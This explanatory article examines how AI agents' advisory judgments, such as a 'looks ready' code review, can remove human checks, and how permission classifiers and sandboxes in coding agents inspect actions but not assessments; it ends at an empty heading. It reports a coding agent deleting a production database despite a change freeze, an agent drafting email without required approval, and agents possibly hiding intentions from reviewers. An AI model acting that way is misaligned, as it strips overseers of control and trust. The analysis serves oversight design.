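# Gating an AI agent's advisory judgments, not only its write actions

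## Advice, actions and the checks between them

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that works through a task in steps, using tools to search files, run commands and call other programs. Organisations that deploy agents mostly control them by limiting what they can change. But agents also produce assessments, such as "ready to approve", "low risk" or "no further action". An assessment changes nothing by itself, but it can determine what happens next, because people and automatic rules may rely on it and stop checking. Gating an agent's advisory judgments means requiring a condition to be met before an assessment can have that effect, as organisations already do before an agent's proposed edit changes a file.

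### One change, from proposal to release

Mara is a developer at a fictional company that processes card payments. She changes the refund code so that it tries again when the bank's server does not answer in time. She submits the change as a *pull request*, a proposed change to shared code that colleagues review before anyone merges it. Her code has a fault that pays the customer twice when the bank has paid the refund but answers late.

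An agent examines the pull request before any colleague does. It runs in a *sandbox*, an environment that limits which files, networks and programs an agent can reach. In this sandbox, it can access a copy of the code and the page where reviewers comment. Each operation the agent requests from its tools goes through a *permission system*, software that runs the operation, asks someone first or refuses. The company has given the agent read-only access to the code, so the permission system refuses *write actions*, operations that directly change something outside the agent, such as editing a file, running a command or sending a payment.

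Real permission systems sort operations in much the same way. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing platform where agents can read logs and documentation freely but need approval to write outside the user's project folders. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a more general version, in which fixed rules block dangerous actions, other rules allow low-risk ones, and a person decides on the rest. An action's class depends on whether it can be undone and how much damage it would do if it were wrong.

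The agent reads Mara's change and posts a comment: "Small change, tests included. Looks ready." The comment is an *advisory judgment*, an assessment that changes nothing by itself but that a person, a program or another agent may act on. Posting it is a write action only in the narrow sense that it adds a line to a web page. Permission to comment doesn't restrict what the agent can write in the comment, and platforms grant it widely. On GitHub, where many software projects keep their code, anyone with read access can review and comment on a proposed change, according to GitHub's *Pull request reviews*.

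Tomas, the human reviewer, has eleven other pull requests waiting. He sees "looks ready", skims the first of six files and clicks Approve. This creates an *approval*, a formal review record that the platform counts towards permission to merge. The company also has a *gate*, a system-enforced rule that a change must satisfy before it takes effect. This gate requires an approval and a full set of passing tests. The tests pass because none of them simulates a late response from the bank. Mara merges the change, it goes live in that evening's release, and by morning some customers have received their refunds twice.

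Two words from the agent shaped the outcome, and no control checked whether they were true. An investigator who looked only for unauthorised changes would find none, because the agent never attempted a forbidden operation and an authorised person gave approval.

### Clearances and flags

"Looks ready" is a *clearance*, an advisory judgment that an item needs less further checking, or none. "This may pay twice, someone should look" would have been a *flag*, an advisory judgment that an item needs more checking. The agent's remark was a *wrong clearance* because Mara's code had a fault of the kind that review exists to catch. It would have been a wrong clearance whether the agent had studied the code at length or barely looked at it.

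A reviewer's *catch rate* is the share of faulty items that the reviewer, human or machine, identifies as faulty. If fifty pull requests contain faults and an agent identifies forty of them, its catch rate is 80 per cent. Wrongly flagging sound pull requests doesn't change that rate. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or its lack of output, instead of checking for oneself. The approval record doesn't show whether Tomas did this or made a sensible bet, as he may have if the agent had been right about the last two hundred pull requests and he was short of time.

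A mistaken flag takes up someone's time but is exposed when they look and find nothing, whereas a mistaken clearance prevents the check that would have exposed it. Some existing systems already treat the two unequally, though not in these terms. Kubernetes, an open-source system for running software across many machines, lets people manage its pull requests by typing commands into comments. According to Kubernetes' *Reviewing for approvers and reviewers*, anyone may type "/hold" on a documentation pull request to stop it from merging automatically, but only members of the organisation may type "/lgtm" ("looks good to me"), and only designated approvers may type "/approve". The asymmetry is incomplete because anyone may also cancel a hold.

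A US rule on radiology triage software, which sorts cases by urgency, is stricter. The federal regulations (eCFR) define a class of software that analyses scans and notifies clinicians of the urgent ones. Such software "does not remove cases from a reading queue", and every case still receives ordinary care by default. The software may therefore flag a scan as urgent, but it may not clear one. A queue blurs this distinction somewhat, because moving one scan to the front makes the others wait longer. When the clinicians reading them are short of time, the lack of a notification can act as a mild clearance.

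Silence raises the same difficulty in code review. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* describes reviews in which the company's agent, Copilot, posted no comments, on the principle that "silence is better than noise". This is meant to spare developers trivial remarks. But an agent that found nothing wrong and an agent that failed to understand the code can both post nothing, and a hurried reader can take either result for approval.

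### How a clearance takes effect

A clearance has consequences only through its effect on the person or system that receives it. Sometimes a person reads it and stops looking, as Tomas did. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built a team of review agents partly because developers are stretched and many pull requests get only a skim. The agents do not approve anything; "that's still a human call", according to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*. Requiring human approval does not determine how much the person reads before approving.

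Risk ratings reach people in a similar way. A team at Google Cloud attaches an AI-written summary to every pull request, describing what changes, what might break and how risky the change is, so that human reviewers can concentrate on what matters. A low rating therefore implies that a change needs less attention. In triage, the effect may only be a delay, as when a nurse opens a patient's message marked "routine" after the others or the next day.

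A check can also disappear when a program reads the clearance and skips a step, even if nobody is tired or trusting. Kubernetes handles its review commands with a program called Prow, which adds a label to a pull request when someone types "/lgtm". Prow's manual page *approve* explains that once the pull request also has the "approved" label and has passed its tests, the software can merge it unaided. As Kubernetes (2022) explained to its contributors, the command both states agreement publicly and triggers the automated merge process.

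An agent's review can gate merges even when its maker intends it as advice. The review by Anthropic's agents always ends with a neutral result, which never blocks a merge. But Anthropic's documentation also explains how teams can have their own programs read the review's severity counts and block a merge if there are serious findings. The neutral result can also have an effect, because checks in GitHub's automation service that depend on an earlier check treat "neutral" as a success, according to GitHub's *Status checks*.

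With risk ratings, the skipped step might be a trial run. A release program could send any change rated "low risk" to all customers at once and try the others on a few customers first. For triage, the Kubernetes documentation project again provides a real example, which needs no AI. Its label for low-priority reports means "deferrable indefinitely", but a program marks a report as stale after 90 days without activity and later closes it unless someone steps in. A report that a person or an agent meant only to postpone can therefore be closed without anyone deciding to close it.

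The remaining recipient is another agent, which may treat the clearance as settled. Anthropic's review agents search for bugs in parallel, and a verification step then discards suspicions that look like false alarms before the system posts its findings. The filter is useful because reviewers soon ignore a tool that flags everything. But each discarded suspicion is a small clearance, and if that clearance is wrong, the human reviewer sees no comment about the suspicion. A purchasing agent that finds a supplier already rated "low risk" may likewise skip its own check of the supplier's bank details.

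Mara's company could meet the same problem in triage. If customers wrote in about double refunds, an agent sorting the complaints might find the earlier comment that the refund code "looks ready". It might treat that tentative remark as established fact, rule out the code as a cause, and file the complaints under "customer misread statement".

These routes can also combine. In the refund case, a person gave approval based on the agent's remark, and a program then acted on that approval. The program could not detect how carefully the person had checked before approving.

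### The same words, with and without effect

Whether a judgment is advice or action depends on what happens next, and its wording is a poor guide. Gerrit, another system for reviewing code, has reviewers give each change a score. A score of +1 means "Looks good to me, but someone else must approve", and +2 means "Looks good to me, approved". Gerrit's manual describes the two as basically the same, except that +2 belongs to people with the final say. Two reviewers may hold the same opinion of the code for the same reasons, but a +2 allows the change to merge, provided that nobody has entered a -2 and the project's other conditions hold, while a +1 is only advice. An administrator can also make the whole label purely informational, so that its scores no longer affect whether a change may merge.

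The effect of a flag also depends on settings. When a GitHub reviewer chooses "Request changes" instead of approving, the review is "purely informational" unless administrators have set a rule that lets it block a merge, according to GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews*. GitHub makes a similar distinction for its own agent. The agent's assessment that a pull request is ready does not count towards merging, but its approval does if administrators have allowed it.

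The same words can have a different effect when the system that processes them changes. *Head up*, a notice on the forum of the software project Istio, told contributors that from the following week "/lgtm" would no longer approve pull requests, although it would still add its label. After the switch, a contributor who typed the command expressed the same opinion as before but no longer approved the pull request. The reverse can happen just as easily. A team may read an agent's risk ratings as background information for months, then write a short script that acts on them. The ratings then determine what the script does, even though the agent's permissions haven't changed.

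Courts have met the same problem with credit scores. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score, it explained its method only in outline and said that its business partners made the actual decisions. EU data protection law restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person, so it mattered whether SCHUFA or the lender had made the decision.

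The CJEU held that calculating the score is such a decision where the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a consumer's loan application in almost all cases where the score was insufficient. The judges also saw a gap in protection if the score counted only as preparation. The agency would not have to explain the score because it had made no decision, and the lender could not explain it because it did not know how the score was calculated. The ruling interprets one article of one law, and the score led to a refusal, not a clearance. Its test still carries over because it depends on how heavily the recipient relies on the output, not on what the producer calls it.

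### What remains to be settled

An inventory of an agent's permissions lists the operations the agent can carry out, but not who relies on its assessments or what they leave undone as a result. The refund case therefore raises questions beyond what the agent is permitted to do. When does a wrong clearance do more harm than a bad edit, and by how much? What do permission systems and sandboxes inspect, and why does a sentence like "looks ready" usually pass? Other open questions are how much people who oversee AI reduce their own checking, how often agents misjudge the work they review, and whether records of real use support what experiments and tests suggest.

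An organisation could require evidence, a second opinion or human review before a clearance takes effect, but each of these takes time, and some may add little. It also needs a way to estimate how many of its clearances are wrong, which is difficult when nobody looks again at what has been cleared. Some existing checks may catch so little that replacing them with an agent's clearance would do no measurable harm.

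## Why a clearance can matter more than an edit

People who design controls for agents usually look for harm in what an agent changes. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) describes software that audits an agent's operations in case an outsider has planted instructions in something the agent reads. The agent can look up the user's own mail, files and bank records without an audit, because a planted lookup "does no harm unless the agent then writes or sends something". That is sensible protection against theft and sabotage, but it would not have helped in the refund case, where the harm came from a check that Tomas skipped.

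### What a clearance takes away

If the agent had written the faulty refund code instead of reviewing it, the edit would have joined Tomas's queue as a pull request, where he could have found the fault. If he had missed it, the tests might still have exposed it, and the change would have left a record that a colleague could use to undo it. Companies build these processes because they expect some edits to be bad.

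A wrong clearance leaves the fault in place and removes a check that might have found it. Doctors face the same problem when they give a second diagnostic test only to patients who tested positive on the first. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, point out that a sick patient who gets a false negative on the first test never gets the second. The two tests together then perform badly, however good the second one is. Similarly, Tomas can spot double payments only in the files he opens, even if he is excellent at it.

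The reviewing agent also checks many people's work. Mara's own changes suffer if she misunderstands how banks time their answers, but if the agent misunderstands it, the same fault can get through from every developer in the company. In *The Specification as Quality Gate*, Zietsman (2026) planted one bug in each of five short functions and had four AI reviewers examine each function five times. One bug broke a medical coding rule that a code for the external cause of an injury cannot be a patient's principal diagnosis. All four reviewers missed it in all five runs, so asking again would not have helped. In an earlier round, a Claude model had found five textbook bugs every time. Zietsman chose the bugs to test for blind spots, so the result shows that such blind spots exist but not how common they are.

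A wrong clearance tends to hide the evidence that it was wrong, because once people stop looking at cleared items, nobody records the faults in them. A bad edit that a reviewer catches leaves a comment or a failed test on file. Some faults in cleared items eventually cause incidents, often long afterwards, but these reveal the wrong clearance only if an investigator traces them back to the review.

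### Verification bias

Medical researchers call this last problem *verification bias*. To measure a test's accuracy, they need a more reliable examination to establish who is ill, but often only patients with a positive result get one. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose PSA level is above a threshold, so they learn little about cancer in the men below it.

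Their worked example shows how far this can distort the figures. A clinic scans 500 people for cancer, and 100 of the scans look abnormal. Of those 100 people, 75 have a biopsy and 50 turn out to have cancer. Of the 400 people with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of them have cancer. Among the biopsied patients, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91 per cent. But if the biopsied patients are typical of their groups, about 67 of the people with abnormal scans have cancer, and so do 50 of those with normal scans. The scan then caught 67 of 117 cancers, or 57 per cent.

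The correction depends heavily on a few patients. If two of the 40 biopsied people with normal scans had cancer, instead of five, the corrected catch rate would be 77 per cent. With one it would be 87 per cent, and with none it would be 100 per cent. Cronin and Vickers found the same weakness in a published study of self-collected swabs for cervical cancer screening, where a single missed case would have cut the corrected rate from the reported 100 per cent to 70 per cent.

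Researchers trained in statistics have often overlooked the bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54 per cent of 112 studies in major medical journals. A company that checks an agent's flags but not its clearances has the same bias in an extreme form. Apart from faults revealed by later incidents, its records contain only faults that the agent flagged, so the agent appears to catch 100 per cent of faults, whatever its true rate. Re-examining a sample of cleared items would correct this, although a small sample can mislead, as the 40 biopsies did.

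### Counting the faults that escape

In a hypothetical example, a company receives 10,000 changes, 200 of them faulty. Its human reviewers catch 60 per cent of the faults and miss 80. The company then adds an agent that catches 90 per cent, and developers fix every fault it flags. That leaves 20 faults among the changes the agent has cleared.

If reviewers still read cleared changes as carefully as before, and their mistakes are independent of the agent's, they catch 12 of those 20 and the other 8 escape. If nobody reads cleared changes, all 20 escape.

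| Agent's catch rate | Who reads the cleared changes | Calculation | Faults that escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | People read everything | 200 × 0.40 | 80 |
| 90% | People, catching 60% of the agent's misses | 200 × 0.10 × 0.40 | 8 |
| 90% | People, catching 20% of the agent's misses | 200 × 0.10 × 0.80 | 16 |
| 90% | Nobody | 200 × 0.10 | 20 |
| 50% | People, catching 60% of the agent's misses | 200 × 0.50 × 0.40 | 40 |
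| 50% | Nobody | 200 × 0.50 | 100 |

If the agent keeps catching 90 per cent of faults, the company can stop reading the changes the agent clears and still let fewer faults through than with human review alone. If the agent's catch rate falls to 50 per cent, perhaps because the company has started writing a different kind of code, 100 of the 200 faults escape, compared with 80 under human review alone. Replacing human review with the agent reduces escapes only if the agent misses a smaller share of faults than people do, which here means less than 40 per cent. This threshold is the same whether faults are common or rare.

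Keeping both reviewers always does at least as well as keeping one, but it can be a poor use of time. When the agent catches 90 per cent of faults, people must read up to 9,820 cleared changes to find 12 faults, or one in every 818. Without the agent, they found one in every 83. A manager who sees reviewers read hundreds of changes without finding anything has good reason to stop them. At a catch rate of 50 per cent, the same reading would find one fault in every 165, which may well be worth the effort. But once the reading has stopped, the company's review records look the same at either catch rate.

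On the same figures, one more faulty edit that goes to human review adds 0.4 expected escapes, because people miss 40 per cent of faults. One wrong clearance that stops people from reading a faulty change adds 0.6, because they would have caught the fault 60 per cent of the time. The clearance is therefore only one and a half times as harmful, and if people caught less than half of the faults, the faulty edit would be worse. The larger danger is the number of wrong clearances. The agent's 20 wrong clearances add 12 escapes, as many as 30 more faulty edits would under human review. If the agent caught only 50 per cent of faults, its 100 wrong clearances would add as many escapes as 150 faulty edits.

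The break-even point also assumes that all faults are equally harmful. Twenty escaped faults do more harm than 80 others if each is more than four times as harmful. It also assumes that people act correctly on every flag. If they dismissed a fifth of the agent's correct flags as false alarms, its 90 per cent catch rate would effectively fall to 72 per cent, and it would need a catch rate of 75 per cent just to match human review.

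Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, includes both kinds of failure in a simulation of SNAP, the US programme that helps low-income households buy food. Experienced staff can check a case before the state pays the benefit, but they do not have time to check everything. The simulation assumes that an AI system flags 80 per cent of the errors visible in the case documents, and that staff correct 80 per cent of the real errors it flags. The AI route therefore does better on visible errors, correcting 64 per cent against 50 per cent for an ordinary search of one part of a case. But if an applicant never mentions a second job, the AI system cannot flag the error because nothing in the documents shows it.

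In the simulation, 27 states and districts started with error rates high enough to incur a federal penalty. When staff checked only the cases the AI system had flagged, 19 of them got below the penalty threshold. When staff also searched the unflagged cases, 26 did. When staff searched without AI flags, using only a statistical risk score, 25 did, but this typically cost about seven times as much as combining flags with a search. These results rest on assumed catch rates, and the assumption that matters most is which types of error the AI system can detect. Depending on what Chohlas-Wood assumed about that, checking flags alone was enough for as few as 14 of the 27 or for all of them.

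### When reviewers miss the same faults

The figure of 8 escapes assumes that people catch 60 per cent of the faults the agent missed, the same share they catch overall. That is often too optimistic, because some faults are hard for everyone, and those are the most likely to remain after the agent's review. If people catch only 20 per cent of the faults the agent missed, 16 escape. This could happen even if people were no worse at reviewing, since they could still catch 120 of the 200 faults by reading everything, but 116 of those would be faults the agent also catches.

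Reviewers have *correlated errors* when one is more likely to miss a fault that the other has missed. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* describes the same effect in medicine, where the second test's catch rate falls among patients whom the first test has passed. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, expresses the problem as a formula for flaws that one AI model writes into code and another fails to detect. The algebra also works for two reviewers of the same code:

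share of faults that both miss = (agent's miss rate × people's miss rate) + covariance

The covariance measures how much the two reviewers tend to miss the same faults. If their errors are independent, it is zero, and 0.10 × 0.40 = 4 per cent of the 200 faults, or 8, get past both reviewers. In the correlated case, 8 per cent, or 16, get past both, so the covariance is 0.08 − 0.04 = 0.04. Ghanem also proposes dividing the observed rate of shared misses by the rate expected if errors were independent, which here gives 2.

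Evidence that separate workers fail together goes back to 1986, when Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers independently write the same missile-defence program. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They ran 48 agent-written programs on a million test cases and found 429 cases in which two or more programs failed together, against about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

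Still, when Ron and colleagues combined the programs in threes and took the majority answer, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. The agents in this experiment wrote code rather than reviewing it, but an unclear requirement can mislead a reviewer in the same way. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compared language models' wrong answers and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, so the problem may grow as models improve. A second agent may therefore add less protection than its own catch rate suggests.

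People and AI systems seem to differ more from each other. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) examined reviews of the instruction files that tell coding agents how to behave. In 109 of the 139 cases where a person and an AI reviewed the same AI-written file, the person raised a concern that the AI had missed. The AI reviewers commented more on formatting, while people more often noticed what the file left out. In breast screening, *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* found that cancers missed by AI had a median size of 9 millimetres, against 21 for those missed by people. But all 26 of its cases were disagreements between the two, so it could not show how often both miss the same cancer.

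When human reviewers tend to miss the same faults as the agent, their review adds less and is harder to justify paying for. If they missed every fault that the agent missed, 20 would escape, the same number as if nobody had read the cleared changes. A company that wants to keep a second reviewer therefore gains most from one that catches faults the agent misses, even if that reviewer's overall catch rate is mediocre.

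### Where advice starts to replace a decision

The arithmetic treats people as either reading or not reading, but research on automation can help us think about the cases in between. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) set out a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. They started from the view that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". They divided the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. A machine can do more or less at each stage.

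In the refund case, opening the changed files is gathering information. A comment such as "no test covers a late answer from the bank" is analysis, and "ready to approve" comes close to selecting an action. Merging the change carries out that action. Write actions belong mostly to this last stage, but a clearance can influence the outcome one or two stages earlier.

In a 2014 meta-analysis, Linda Onnasch and colleagues pooled the results of 18 experiments to examine what happens as machines take over more of these stages. They ranked the experimental conditions by how much the machine did, then correlated the rankings with people's performance. Correlations range from −1 to +1. More automation went with better performance while the machine worked (+0.51) and worse performance when it broke down and people had to take over (−0.34). In the six experiments that compared support for analysis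 with support for selecting an action, both correlations were stronger, at +0.68 and −0.90.

On this evidence, a failure harms people's performance much more once a machine begins to choose for them, even before it carries out any actions itself. This supports the argument about clearances only indirectly, because the experimenters measured how well people coped after a complete breakdown, which they could hardly fail to notice, whereas a wrong clearance looks just like a correct one. Only nine of the 18 experiments measured performance after a breakdown, so the figure of −0.90 rests on few results. Most participants were students. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study operators of complex systems, agree with critics that models of this kind may not describe how people behave in real operating environments.

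### Advice that people can ignore

People can keep reading after an agent gives its opinion. If Tomas had read all six files anyway, "looks ready" would have done no harm, and even a mediocre agent can help people who keep checking. In the invented example, an agent that catches only 50 per cent of faults still reduces escapes as long as people catch more than 20 per cent of the faults it leaves. It takes experiments to find out how far people's attention actually falls. Ghanem argues that it falls partly because people see the machine's verdict before forming their own, but presents this as a hypothesis with only indirect support.

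Ignoring the advice also defeats much of its purpose, since organisations often introduce clearances to save reading time. It may even be rational to stop checking cleared changes. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer that checked AI-written financial briefs against company accounts, looking up one line at a time. The reviewer knew how often the briefs contained errors. In 96 per cent of its reviews, it looked up either nothing or all nine lines, switching from nothing to everything at an error rate somewhere between 2 and 5 per cent. Wherever it checked fully, it caught every planted error. In the invented example, only about 0.2 per cent of the changes cleared by the 90 per cent agent are faulty, far below that switching point. People may behave differently, but a second agent behind the first could easily stop checking.

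A clearance can also replace a check that would have added little. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) describes an agent that asked a forecasting tool for advice before publishing something. The tool returned a risk score of zero, and the agent took this as support and published without further verification. Earlier checks had already justified publication, and the evaluators recorded no violation.

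The same holds where human review is superficial. If reviewers catch only 10 per cent of 200 faults, they miss 180, whereas an agent that replaces them and catches 50 per cent misses 100. The break-even point depends on the human catch rate, so a company that has never measured that rate cannot know whether an agent's clearances make things better or worse.

### When an edit is the greater danger

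Mistakes do less harm when people can undo them. Ghanem makes reversibility the most important criterion for deciding how much an AI system may do alone, because it "converts an error into a cost". A clearance is reversible in that anyone can reopen the review, but someone first has to learn that the clearance was wrong, and reopening the review does not recover the money that the refund code has paid out. Ghanem's framework allows an AI system to rank security alerts and merge duplicates without supervision, partly because this involves "no action taken on the environment". But an analyst may never reach an alert that the system has ranked last, and an intruder can do irreversible damage while it goes unread. Ghanem recognises part of this risk and requires audits of how the ranking drifts over time.

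An edit is more dangerous than a clearance when it takes effect before anyone can check it. In the invented example, a faulty edit that no one reviews adds one escape, compared with 0.6 for a wrong clearance. In 2025, a coding agent deleted a company's live production database even though its instructions declared a freeze on changes. No one reviewed the command before it ran. The company recovered the database from a snapshot kept by the platform. The vendor then separated development work from live data, improved rollback and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. Gating the agent's advisory judgments would have prevented none of the damage. The same is true when an agent sends a payment to the wrong account or publishes a customer's private records.

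Some edits remove a check. If an agent can rewrite the tests or switch off the approval rule, one edit can have the same effect as thousands of wrong clearances, because every later change passes without the check. Under Ghanem's framework, only people may decide to disable a control, however reliable the AI system has been.

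## What permission systems and sandboxes inspect

Permission systems exist to prevent harm like the deleted database and the disabled approval rule. AI companies have recently changed them to interrupt people less often, and a second AI model now decides many requests that used to go to a person. To see how these systems handle a clearance, suppose someone at Mara's company asks a coding agent to review her refund change, run the tests, post an opinion on the pull request and report back.

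### The request in Claude Code

In its original mode, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code asks the user before running commands or changing files. Users accept 93 per cent of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In auto mode, now the default for interactive terminal sessions, a second model called the classifier decides instead.

Auto mode sorts the agent's operations into three tiers. Reading and searching files are on a fixed list of allowed operations because they change nothing. Edits inside the project folder also skip the classifier, because people can review them later in the project's change history. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services. The classifier first gives a quick answer, block or allow, and reasons through the case only if that answer is "block". Its instructions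 contain more than twenty rules against actions such as mass deletion, sending internal data outside the company, and pushing code straight to the main branch without review.

The agent can therefore open Mara's six files freely, but the classifier must approve running the tests. The agent posts the comment through a command or a call to GitHub, so the classifier receives the words "Looks ready" as part of the operation. But the classifier only has to check whether the user authorised the operation and whether it could do damage. The user asked for a comment, and posting one destroys nothing, so the comment should pass whether or not the code is ready.

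Anthropic describes no check on what the agent tells the user. It removes the agent's messages from the classifier's input, so the classifier judges "what the agent did, not what the agent said". Otherwise the agent might talk the classifier into a bad decision, for instance by claiming the user had already approved something. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier did worse at catching overeager actions when it also received the agent's messages and tool results. Withholding the messages from the classifier therefore makes sense, but the user still reads them and may be just as easy to persuade.

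In auto mode, a classifier now reviews each message that Claude sends to another agent and can block it before delivery. According to Anthropic, it blocks anything that goes beyond the user's request, targets unfamiliar infrastructure or appears to follow hostile instructions, and these criteria don't cover a "looks ready" judgment that is merely mistaken.

The exemption of project edits from checks depends on someone reviewing them later. If the agent describes its edits as small and safe, the user may not review them, and auto mode cannot detect that.

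The classifier's "allow" also works as a clearance, because nobody examines the operation before it runs. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier let through 17 per cent of 52 overeager actions taken from real sessions, a small sample, and wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 ordinary ones. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent to the action.

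### The request in Codex

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, relies more on a sandbox. By default, Codex can read files, edit within set folders and run local commands, but it has no network access. It must ask for approval to do anything outside those limits. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a setting that sends these requests to a separate reviewer agent instead of a person. The reviewer is meant to block leaks of private data, searches for passwords, lasting damage to security settings and destructive actions.

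Codex could read Mara's code and run the tests without review, as long as the tests need no network access. Posting the comment does need network access, so the reviewer would have to approve it. The reviewer has more information than Claude Code's classifier because it receives the agent's visible updates and relevant tool results as well as the user's messages. It could in principle notice that the agent had opened only one of the six files. But OpenAI does not include a mistaken assessment in its list of dangers, and auto-review would not check the agent's reply to the user because it "only evaluates actions that ask to cross a boundary".

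| Step in the request | Claude Code in auto mode | Codex with auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Read Mara's files | Allowed without the classifier | Allowed inside the sandbox |
| Run the tests | Classifier checks the command | Allowed inside the sandbox |
| Post "Looks ready" on the pull request | Classifier checks the operation | Reviewer checks the request to leave the sandbox |
| Tell the user "Looks ready" | No check described | No check described |

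*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. In tests on invented cases, it refused 90.3 per cent of overeager actions and 99.3 per cent of actions caused by planted instructions. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could do things inside the sandbox that the reviewer never sees. The reviewer can also miss an agent wrongly clearing something, even when the agent isn't hiding its intentions.

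### Proposals from researchers

Research proposals have much the same focus. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) surveyed 21 systems that let individual users decide what an agent may do. They also tried five commercial agents: Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes.

The taxonomy follows a permission from the user's choice to its enforcement. Users may specify what they want in plain language, through fixed options such as "always" and "never", with security labels or structured rules, or in code. Some systems don't let users specify anything. The system then derives an internal policy by using the user's rule exactly, translating it, or having an AI model predict what the user would want. To enforce the policy, it may use ordinary software, code written by an AI model, an AI judge, or a prompt that asks the user each time.

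Twelve of the 21 systems protect what Michael and Roesner call task flow, the data and instructions that determine which tools an agent uses and how. Three protect only against data leaks, and six do not define a threat. None of these categories concerns the quality of an agent's judgments. Among the threats that Michael and Roesner want future work to consider, the closest to this concern is an attacker who plants false data so that an agent advertises the attacker's product.

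They got this result partly because they included only permission systems for agents that use tools, and left out work on controlling the output of a language model alone. But a company looking to control its agents would probably start with the kind of system they included.

The commercial agents mostly offered either frequent prompts or an AI reviewer that users could barely control. Michael and Roesner set Claude's permission for creating email drafts to "Needs approval", but it created a draft without asking, and they reproduced this at least three times. Users may therefore have less control than the settings suggest, even over actions.

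Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, do give the missing protection a name. They call it *judgment integrity* and define it with an equation:

J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

Here q is the user's request, d is the material the agent must assess, J is its verdict, and δ is added text that should not change the right answer, such as a sentence in a scientific paper claiming that leading experts consider it the best in its field. An agent has judgment integrity if no such addition changes its verdict. Qu and colleagues rated 11 defences against this standard and found that none met it fully. Five offered partial protection, mainly by detecting or removing planted instructions, and six offered none. They point out that a biased reviewing agent can rate a paper too favourably without making any unauthorised tool calls.

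They consider judgment integrity harder to enforce than limits on actions because the agent must read the material it judges. The equation only rules out manipulation, but an agent can also be wrong when nobody is trying to mislead it. An agent that answered "looks ready" to every pull request would satisfy the equation. Nobody manipulated the agent that reviewed Mara's code, so even full judgment integrity would not have caught the fault.

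### Trust labels and endorsement

*Information-flow control* is a security method that attaches labels to data and tracks them as programs copy and combine it. One label can record how secret the data is and another how much to trust it. When a program combines data from two sources, the result gets the lower of the two trust levels. Each tool has a minimum trust level, and the system blocks it from running on data below that level.

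*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) applies this to agents that remember earlier work. In its example, an agent saves an invoice on Monday that contains an attacker's false account number, and on Tuesday the user asks the agent to pay the invoice. The account number is still labeled untrusted, so a payment tool that requires trusted data will not accept it. Data also stays untrusted after an AI model processes it, so a summary of an untrusted email is untrusted too.

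In Girrens and Wang's main test, the strict label checks cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 0.4 per cent to zero, but they also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 53 to 29 per cent. Many legitimate tasks depend on outside information, which the system refused to act on.

Security engineers therefore allow exceptions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains that *endorsement* lets a system treat selected untrusted data as trusted for a defined purpose. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which sets out formal rules for information flow in AI agents, gives a short code example. A test rejects a piece of untrusted data, the program endorses the data without changing it, and the same test then accepts it.

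A clearance works like an endorsement. When Mara submits her change, the company does not yet trust it enough to release it. Tomas's approval raises that trust without changing the code, so the fault that pays customers twice is still there. The agent's "looks ready" had already raised trust informally, leading Tomas to skim code that he might otherwise have read.

Information-flow control, like Kubernetes with its review commands, makes it easier to lower trust than to raise it. Mixing in doubtful data lowers trust automatically, but raising it takes a special step.

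The formal rules include a safeguard that code review lacks. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, an endorsement does not raise trust if untrusted data determined whether the program reached that endorsement. Under that rule, the agent's verdict could not make Mara's code trusted, because the agent based its verdict on the code. Taken literally, the rule would disqualify Tomas too, since he also has to read the code. Practical systems avoid this by treating a person's decision as trusted from the start. But when Tomas approves mainly because of the agent's comment, GitHub records an ordinary human approval and does not record the comment's influence on it.

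Asking a person to endorse an action has other weaknesses. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) warn that attackers can target the person's judgment and that repeated requests wear people down.

The comparison is limited because a formal endorsement takes effect at once, whereas a clearance matters only if someone relies on it. Also, trust labels record where data came from, so they cannot show whether a trusted reviewer was right.

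### Misleading summaries

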